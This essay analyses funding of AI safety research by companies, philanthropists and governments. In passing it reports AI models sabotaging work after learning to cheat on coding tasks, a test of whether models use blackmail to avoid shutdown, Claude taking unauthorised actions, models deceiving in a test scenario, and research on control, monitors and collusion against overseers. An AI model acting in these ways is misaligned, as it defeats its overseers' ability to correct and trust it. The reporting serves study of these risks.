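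A company that funds work on multi-agent safety captures little of the benefit. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Suppose AI agents from four companies caused a similar crash and the companies shared the damages equally. A company that had paid for a way to prevent the crash would have saved only a quarter of those damages, and its rivals would have saved the rest. Testing the method might also require the rivals to cooperate, which can raise problems under competition law.

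Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it, much as biologists use mice. News of a deceptive model could alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed the danger. Model organisms are usually simpler than the company's products, so studying them seemed unlikely to improve those products.

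The analysis fits most of the paper counts, but Delaney and colleagues already knew the counts when they wrote it, so their forecasts are a better test.

### How the forecasts turned out

In September 2024 they predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Safety by design looks for methods that would be safer from the start than deep learning, which today's language models use. One version aims for a mathematical proof that a system's risk is below a set limit. They expected companies to do somewhat more work in four other categories that had few papers.

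| Category | Forecast | Examples of company work in 2025–26 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Still unattractive, except perhaps to Anthropic | Anthropic's 56 models with hidden behaviours; OpenAI's models trained on wrong answers | Wrong |
| Multi-agent safety | More relevant, but with the same barriers | Google DeepMind's proposals for markets of AI agents | Mostly right |
| Safety by design | Still unattractive | A little theory | Right so far |
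| Control | Some growth, if outsiders showed promising results | Work at all three companies | Right |
| Honest AI | Some growth, if results were promising | OpenAI's "confessions" | Right |
| Power-seeking | Some growth, if models began to show it | Anthropic's test of whether models use blackmail to avoid shutdown | Right |
| Unlearning | Some growth | Anthropic's data filtering and removable knowledge | Right |

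OpenAI's work is the clearest evidence against the forecast for model organisms, because the forecast made an exception for Anthropic. In early 2025, researchers outside the companies found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. That June, OpenAI reported that training on wrong answers in a single subject, such as car maintenance, could have the same effect, and that a little training on correct answers reversed the effect. Customers often train models further on their own data, so companies have a commercial reason to understand this problem.

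Anthropic found a practical use for such models too. In November 2025 it reported that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it became more likely to sabotage other work. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic said it was using this remedy for Claude. The forecast therefore seems to have failed mainly because model organisms were more useful to products than expected.

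Fear of bad publicity also deterred companies less than the analysis implied. Anthropic's *Alignment* page features an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, which are more embarrassing than a flaw that researchers deliberately put into a test model.

The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that safety research on AI agents, whether alone or in groups, was notably absent from company papers up to March 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind researchers published proposals for markets in which agents trade with one another and for safeguards covering large groups of agents. But few people anywhere work on multi-agent safety, although experts consider tests of multi-agent systems highly tractable. This makes it the best example of companies neglecting feasible work. The neglect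 has continued even though demand for agents has grown quickly, which suggests that shared blame is a real obstacle.

Safety by design is a weaker example, because it may not be tractable. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. The proof describes agents in general and doesn't provide a safer design. Experts disagreed sharply about whether another $10m would achieve much in provable safety, so a company could reasonably decide not to fund it.

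The four forecasts of growth were easier to get right because the whole field was growing. A better test would be whether each category's share of company papers rose. Anyone could check this by repeating the original count, since the code and the list of papers are public.

Delaney and colleagues also thought that filtering dangerous information out of the training data would probably work less well than unlearning, because a model might infer what was missing or lose general ability. That judgement about tractability now looks doubtful, because *Deep Ignorance* reported evidence against it a year later. A company that neglected filtering in 2024 might still have been following a reasonable expert opinion.

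### Research on deployed products

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on testing and aligning models before release and neglect the harm products do afterwards. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. When the researchers divided credit for joint papers by authorship, safety and reliability made up about one in six company papers and one in eight university papers.

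The count of 383 company papers uses a broad definition of safety. A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "evaluation", "testing", "bias" and "privacy", and if an OpenAI model then classified it as being about safety or reliability. Even the alignment category includes work that makes models more helpful or functional. Some of the papers therefore probably describe ordinary product improvements, and the total is a poor measure of how hard companies work to prevent catastrophes.

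The main evidence of neglect is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527, adjusted for authorship), not of their safety papers. It also comes from a keyword search that counts any paper with "financial" in its abstract towards finance, even one about predicting share prices. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety.

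Dividing the number of papers in each area by total output gives a fairer comparison, because the universities published more than twice as much.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
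| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies did relatively more work than universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. Companies have good reason to fix these faults because customers notice them. They did much less on misinformation, where most of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers. We would expect this pattern from the three incentives, although many of the paper counts are tiny. Universities did no better on persuasion and related risks, and neither group had a paper on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

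Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and the belief, common in the leading companies, that the greatest danger comes from the model itself. If a company avoids studying medical errors for fear of lawsuits, it is leaving useful work undone. But a company may instead spend the money on preventing an AI takeover because it thinks a takeover would be worse. The expert survey can't settle the disagreement because too few people rated the ethics, fairness and privacy areas.

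Deployment research is also unusually hard for anyone else to take over, because only the companies have full records of how people use their products. Outsiders must rely on public incidents and small collections of leaked or donated chats. A study that would cost a company little may therefore be impossible for a university. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to privacy-protected records and legally protecting the companies that provide them.

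### Computing power, staff and time

Companies' spending would be better evidence than their publications. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The promise was generous compared with the 5% share for safety that Gan's model assumes, but because it didn't cover computing power acquired later, the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total grew tenfold.

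In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. They spoke anonymously, but Leike, who resigned that month, also complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

This is the clearest case of a company giving safety research less than it had said the work needed. It doesn't prove that the team could have used the full 20% well, since nearly every AI team wants more processors. But OpenAI chose the figure itself, and its public promise did not protect the team's share from competing demands.

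The most useful public figures for 2026 are about staff. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. The 150 engineers outnumber the technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, which a 2025 count put at 85. But teams could return to their old work once they met certain security criteria. Customers also pay for reliability and privacy, so the move doesn't show that Anthropic would put as many people on work with no commercial use.

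OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had recently lost several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

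Anthropic went further that autumn and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

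Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a very substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But how far the delay set Anthropic back depends on what it would otherwise have done with its processors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set it back little. A record of how the company used its computing power before and during the delay would show whether this was the case. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not put off, though share prices can move for many reasons.

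The stated aims also don't fit the idea that companies do only what is easy. In the expert survey, respondents rated the security of model weights much higher for importance than for tractability. But the weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, so Anthropic itself gets much of the benefit of protecting them. Spending on alignment beyond what customers demand would be stronger evidence that the company puts safety above profit.

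The delay surprised at least one critic. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's share-sale documents that it would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. One per cent of that is $8bn, more than ten times the $764m in the broadest public list of safety grants since 2005. So a small change in how one company divides its computing power could matter more than all those grants, though the commitments cover future years.

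### Why companies might spend enough

A company whose founders fear AI may pay for unprofitable safety research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure gives the directors legal room to fund unprofitable research, but it doesn't set how much they must spend.

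The founders' influence may also weaken as the company grows. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a split between Anthropic, now a public company, and the safety movement that helped create it.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people mention it. Rivals can also adopt any safety methods Anthropic publishes. If this works, the hiring advantage offsets the cost of safety research, and the whole industry benefits from Anthropic's spending.

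Mowshowitz (2026) raises two objections in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what attracts recruits. And Anthropic has most influence when it leads the industry, so the strategy also pushes everyone to develop more powerful AI faster. A further weakness is that the mechanism rewards only practices that job candidates have heard of. It may work well for interpretability or a published safety policy, but few people choose an employer because it replicates experiments or maintains testing tools.

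Low spending on an agenda may also reflect a sensible division of labour. Only companies can test unreleased models and use them to speed up safety research. Universities can study interpretability on small, free models, which suits academics because it leads to papers. A company that left such research to universities and spent its own money on monitoring its strongest models might be using that money well. This defence is weaker for multi-agent safety, where a realistic test may need models from several companies, and for deployment research, where only the companies have the data.

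Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether AI companies underfund tractable safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Counting papers therefore probably understates how much research companies do, but nobody outside can use the unpublished results.

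Regulation could make safety research profitable. Amodei's proposed law would require independent testing and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, or about $183m a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, and a $10m safety project let the company meet the legal standard ten days sooner, the project would bring in about $180m of extra revenue, even if no customer cared about safety.

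Companies would then have a strong incentive to pass the required tests, but a weaker one to make them demanding. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and that outside testers may do the same if companies prefer to hire lenient ones. They therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on it. A law that required each model to be tested separately would also do little for multi-agent safety unless it specified who was responsible when several companies' agents caused harm together.

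## Do philanthropists and governments fill the gaps or repeat them?

AI companies do little research on multi-agent safety, partly because their rivals would share the benefit. Philanthropists and governments don't face that competition, so they could fund this work and other feasible research that earns companies little. Whether they do depends largely on who selects their grants.

### How five funders choose

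Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grantmakers find and assess projects. Trainees on its technical team write reports on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40m over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5m. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) marks eight areas as favourites, including control evaluations and practical uses of interpretability. It sets a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.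 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list is biased towards areas its evaluators know.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its selection method, the S-process, outside evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar given to an applicant would do. Tallinn similarly estimates how far to trust each evaluator. Software then simulates ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. This is close to the equal-return condition, but it uses evaluators' guesses instead of measured returns.

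The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3m in grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29m of this went to AI. Recipients included Palisade Research ($1.1m), FAR.AI ($0.9m) and METR ($0.5m), all of which test or study AI models. Seven grants totalling about $1.7m went to small groups and individuals working on agent foundations and related theory, which companies have little reason to fund.

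Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, runs a similar process that any large donor can join. Donors and evaluators rank the projects they would fund. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second donor pays the rest. It has no set research areas, and no one can veto another donor's grant. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute about $20m, with recommendations due in October. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct.

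The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropists. The first round awarded £27m to 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. The five first-stage criteria in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. The winners include economists who study incentives for AI systems and physicists who want to make training more predictable.

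The government's Alignment Project is large for this kind of research. It began with £15m, while Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight came to only about $12m, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But AI companies supply some of the project's money. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total funding, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

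The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, builds each programme around a programme director's ideas. David Dalrymple designed its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular use. The programme's budget is more than twice that of the Alignment Project's first round. The experts O'Brien and colleagues consulted disagreed more about the tractability of this agenda than about that of any other.

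### Coverage of the agendas experts favoured

The research areas of the two open calls can be compared with the experts' tractability ratings. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the British call's areas, which range from cryptography to interpretability.

| Agenda | Tractability (out of 5) | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons | 4.33 | Separate call for capability evaluations | Outside its scope |
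| Control | 4.25 | Favourite | One of its two goals |
| Tests of multi-agent systems | 4.14 | No area of its own | Partly, under economics and game theory |
| Applied interpretability | 4.00 | Favourite | Interpretability in general |
| Data filtering | 3.50 | No area of its own | No area of its own |
| Features and circuits | 3.17 | Included, but with a preference for new methods | Interpretability in general |

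Open Philanthropy's favourites match the ratings fairly well. It also asked interpretability researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach, so it was trying to counter a trend. AISI likewise writes in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

The funding calls covered multi-agent safety and data filtering less well. Open Philanthropy's call includes hidden messages between models and collusion against human overseers, but not most other ways AI systems could cause harm together. The Alignment Project's interest in game theory is closer to the theoretical work on incentives, which experts rated lower than tests. Researchers could still apply with projects outside the listed areas, though these were less likely to get a grant.

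### Few people to judge proposals

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team was on course to give away more than $140m that year, up from $40m in 2024. It had only three grant investigators, or about $47m for each. Mendel writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that when the team isn't funding something worthwhile, the likely reason is that the team lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

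A colleague of Mendel's commented that if Mendel had not joined, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those fields much less well. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size for the same reason. This is the most direct evidence that a shortage of skilled staff can leave tractable work unfunded, though both grantmakers were trying to recruit more.

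A critic of Coefficient reached a related conclusion after three calls with its staff. The critic thought that it could fund research on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood why experienced theorists considered that research promising. Hiring one grantmaker with a different background might solve this problem, though adding more staff with the same background wouldn't.

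Other funders are short of time too. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on them. That is about nine minutes per application, with no time left for discussion, and Mowshowitz spent considerably longer. FAR.AI received $12m from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts because it lacks evaluation capacity. Researchers those experts don't know therefore can't get this money, however good their projects are.

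### Dependence on one large donor

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient to direct about $1bn from Good Ventures to AI projects in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totaled about a thirtieth of that. If Good Ventures or Coefficient's staff misjudged an agenda, few other donors could replace the money.

AI safety lost a large donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which the exchange's founders financed, had given the field an estimated $32m that year. In *New roles on my team* (2023), an Open Philanthropy grantmaker recalls being quickly drawn into full-time work on rescue grants for groups that had lost FTX money. The collapse therefore also took up the time of one of the few people who could assess new work, and a more normal grant programme resumed only around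 late January 2023.

Funders are trying to spread the risk among more donors. About $9.7m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons had the same aim, but about three-fifths of the money expected for its first round came from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn's $10m depended on the other donors together giving as much.

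Concentrated funding makes donors' mistakes more harmful, but it isn't evidence that they are making any. There is no public evidence that Good Ventures has refused to fund a tractable technical agenda that Coefficient's staff wanted to support. A large donor can also move faster than a committee of small ones.

### Bold bets

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few will achieve enough to justify the rest. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes this approach, with the expectation that "most of these grants will yield no or modest returns". The law that set up ARIA similarly allows it to favour research with a high risk of failure.

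Suppose a funder can choose between a project with a 90% chance of producing one unit of benefit and a project with a 2% chance of producing 100 units. The expected benefits are 0.9 and 2, so a hits-based funder should choose the second. But if the second project's true chance is 0.5%, its expected benefit falls to 0.5 and the first is better. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance, and Open Philanthropy's staff had trouble predicting even ordinary milestones. A funder that favors bold projects could therefore reject reliable work by mistake and never find out.

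Open Philanthropy's 2025 call discouraged moonshots and favoured experiments on existing models, and the Alignment Project made feasibility one of its criteria, so neither fits the worry that funders choose bold bets over tractable work. ARIA's programme on provable safety is a better example of a bold bet, but its money comes from a budget for risky science and might otherwise have gone to a field other than AI.

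### Papers, replication and shared tools

The Alignment Project's rules put replication at a disadvantage. Applicants have to explain what would be original about their project, and it must go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. A team that wanted to repeat an important experiment exactly could do well on feasibility and practical use but would struggle on innovation.

None of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call for proposals is devoted to replication, although one covers interpretability benchmarks, which would give researchers a shared way to compare methods. The call also offered general support to research organisations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants were nearly all general support. A group can use such money to maintain software or check old results, but a list of grants would not show this.

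Governments have paid for at least one important shared tool. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, so that evaluators don't each have to build their own. Such tools need continuing maintenance, and AISI can keep its own engineers on them for years, whereas outside researchers usually depend on grants with an end date. When AISI announced its 60 awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

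These rules and lists are only indirect evidence. None of the five funders publishes its rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether they turned down good replication projects or received almost none.

### Work that outside funders backed first

Control is the best example of philanthropists acting before companies. Redwood Research, which developed the agenda, received $9.4m from Open Philanthropy in 2021, $10.7m in 2022 and $5.3m in 2023, plus $6.6m from FTX. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024, but all three leading companies were working on it by late 2025. Redwood formalised the agenda only in 2023, after trying other lines of research. The donors were therefore funding a team that later found a tractable agenda, one they could not have chosen in 2021.

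Researchers at AISI, a government body, worked with the nonprofit EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance*, a tougher test of data filtering than any company had published. AISI's own staff therefore filled a gap that its grant programme doesn't mention by name.

Training on human feedback is a less comfortable example. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30m in March 2017, three months before researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published their backflip experiment. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the grant supported the organisation as a whole. The grant may have helped develop an important alignment method, but it also helped build a leading developer of powerful AI. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay calls it "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

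AE Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles, chooses alignment projects partly because they are neglected. In December 2023 it announced a programme to try many unusual approaches to alignment, which it could fund with profits from client work. One approach, self-other overlap, trains a model to have similar internal activity when it reasons about itself and about someone else. The idea, which comes from research on empathy, is that this similarity will make it harder for the model to deceive people.

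In a 2024 test scenario, a would-be burglar asked a model which room to go to, and the model could lie to protect a valuable object. The method cut deceptive answers from 74% to 17% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and worked even better on two larger models. This is a stage 1 result from a simple scenario close to the training examples, so it doesn't show that the method would stop a capable agent from deceiving its developers. But it was a cheap test of an idea that no company had taken up. A success rate for the whole programme would be a better guide to whether neglected approaches are neglected for good reasons, but nobody has published one.

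### The new money

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. The company went public the next month, and the Associated Press valued it at roughly $1.75tn after its first day of trading. At that price, the founders' pledges would be worth $14bn for every 1% of the company they own. That is 14 times what Muehlhauser expected Coefficient to direct to AI from Good Ventures in 2026. The founders can donate shares without losing control of the company, which removes one reason to wait.

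The pledge specifies what share of their wealth the founders will give, but not when or to which causes. They could spend most of it on global health or education, and even the money for AI might go mainly to policy. They know the technical field unusually well, so they may need less advice than most rich donors. But their views on which agendas matter helped shape Anthropic's research, and if they choose grants using the same views, they may neglect the same agendas the company does.

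Many other shareholders and employees will also have money to give. Mowshowitz expects that, by default, they will choose safe and easily understood projects, or give through cautious organisations that tend to make the same mistakes. They may also miss small or strange opportunities and take years to give much away. Mowshowitz is promoting an alternative, but his reasoning is plausible. A busy engineer with $50m to donate can check a well-known evaluation group's reputation in an afternoon, while judging an unknown mathematician could take weeks.

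The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began by funding community organisations rather than technical safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5m of the fund's first $50m went to 208 such organisations across the United States. The foundation has promised the fund another $50m in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation plans to give away $1bn across all its causes in 2026, so even a small share for model safety could exceed the Alignment Project's entire first round.

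### Money or people?

Muehlhauser argues that a shortage of people now limits grantmaking more than a shortage of money does. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but few advisers can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30m in the first year. Muehlhauser writes that if Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

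A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10m. The commenter was puzzled about why grantmakers, if they have more money than they can spend, don't give it to groups like these.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Some groups want money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to beat Coefficient's other options. Others have only recently become able to grow, or are waiting for staff to review them. The last two reasons are about a shortage of grantmakers, but the first is about a shortage of other donors, and the second suggests that Coefficient's money is still scarce enough for it to be selective.

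Another commenter put the field at roughly 1,400 full-time staff and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 staff for each grantmaker, which doesn't sound like a severe shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of people who could enter the field with funding matters more than the number already in it. Creating a new organisation also takes far more time than renewing a grant. Both points are fair, but the ratio suggests that grantmakers could manage if they mostly renewed grants to existing groups.

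Money is clearly also a limit at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recommended more in 2025 than the $10m to $20m it had planned, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists additional grants for other donors to consider. Mowshowitz would have been happy for the groups chosen in 2026 to receive vastly more than the round had available.

Which limit is tighter therefore depends on the kind of work. Established groups mostly need donors, while new agendas need people who can recognise a good idea and find someone to pursue it. If new donors gave $5bn a year and each grantmaker handled $50m, the field would need 100 grantmakers, twice the commenter's estimate. Without them, most of the new money would probably go to organisations that donors already know.

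Coefficient's high hiring standards cause part of the shortage. It extended a 2026 application deadline because too few people had applied, yet several commenters complained that organisations in the field beg for applicants and then reject nearly all of them. Mendel accepts that the team's standards may be too high. Universities and research councils often use part-time outside reviewers, and one commenter suggested that AI safety funders do the same. Such reviewers would help most with technical agendas that the permanent staff don't understand, although many of the best ones work for AI companies or for groups that want grants.

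### Prizes, priority lists and new organisations

Funders have also tried to get neglected work done by offering prizes. Prizes, like advance market commitments, pay only for results, so they work best when judges can easily recognise success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make a model report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The contest brought in many ideas cheaply, but the problem remains unsolved, and three years later experts rated its tractability at only 3.25.

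The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won first or second. Google researchers soon found that on six of those 11 tasks, performance improved again once models were large enough. The prize produced useful tests at little cost, but the changing results show how hard it is to choose an endpoint that still matters a year later.

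Lists of priority areas seem to attract newcomers. The Alignment Project's applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, many more than there are recognised safety organisations. A list can also steer researchers away from crowded topics, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with sparse autoencoders. But it also reflects its writers' blind spots. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns that some areas have more detail because AISI and its partners had worked on them, not because they matter more.

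Publishing a list also doesn't guarantee good applications. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, writes that many critical gaps remain for which the team has not received good applications. The team closed its open call in January 2026, and its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance explains that staff would spend more time looking for gaps and filling them directly. They now decide what is missing, design a project and recruit a founder to run it. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include better technology for chain-of-thought monitoring and more specialised outside auditors, both of which could be useful without producing many papers.

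Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced Project Tailwind, a call for ambitious new initiatives that extends this approach to AI safety more broadly. Muehlhauser reports strong success in recruiting founders so far but gives no figures, and the approach takes much more staff time per dollar than an open call.

Mendel describes a case in which the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel instead gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1m to attempt something larger in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They founded a company, Theorem, and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their group at the start-up programme Y Combinator. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.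 This is good evidence that a grantmaker can create a project that no one had proposed, but the valuation reflects investors' expectations of profit and is not evidence that the company has made AI safer.

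## Is tractable work the right thing to fund more?

Grantmakers could get much better at finding tractable projects and still spend their money badly. Some critics think solving the most feasible safety problems achieves little, because companies would solve them anyway, or even does harm, because it lets companies release dangerous systems sooner. AI systems have also begun to do some of this research, far more cheaply than people can.

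### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that feasible work can do harm. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy a system while the problem looks unsolved. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well deploy the system anyway. Legible problems include a model saying it wants to wipe out humanity or helping terrorists build bioweapons. Wei Dai was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, because most readers would dismiss them, but later published a list. Many are philosophical, such as how to make AI systems reason competently about ethics.

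The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies will hold back a very powerful system until its legible problems look solved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Illegible problems don't delay deployment, so an earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
4. Researchers and funders also tend to overlook illegible problems, so few people are working on them.

Wei Dai concludes that, for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai also considers it better than working on the problem directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't understand.

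Whether a grant to solve a legible problem reduces risk depends on how likely the company is to wait for a solution before deploying, and on how much research on illegible problems lowers the risk in the meantime. Suppose that deploying a system with the legible problem would add three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that the grant would solve the problem six months sooner. If the company would have deployed anyway, the grant removes three points of risk. If the company would have waited, the grant removes none of that risk and brings deployment forward, which leaves six fewer months for research on illegible problems. If each month of that research lowers the risk by half a point, the loss is also three points, and the grant does harm on balance if the company is more likely than not to wait. If each month lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, the grant does harm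 on balance only if the company is at least 83% likely to wait. Nobody has measured how much a month of this research lowers the risk.

Several commenters doubted that companies would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200m contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai replied that the argument still holds if one replaces "legible" problems with those "actually likely to gate deployment".

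This reply keeps the argument valid but makes the claim much narrower, because it now covers only problems that delay a release. Such problems exist, as Anthropic's pretraining delay and OpenAI's blocking evaluation for GPT-6 Astra show. But Anthropic's planned delay was about six weeks, and ending a delay of that length early would take away little of the time researchers need for a deep philosophical problem.

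Other safety work improves a system without changing its release date. Wei Dai had the idea after feeling uneasy about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that a poor specification of how its models should behave was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. The commenter thought that without Carlsmith's help, dangerous AI would arrive just as fast and with a worse specification.

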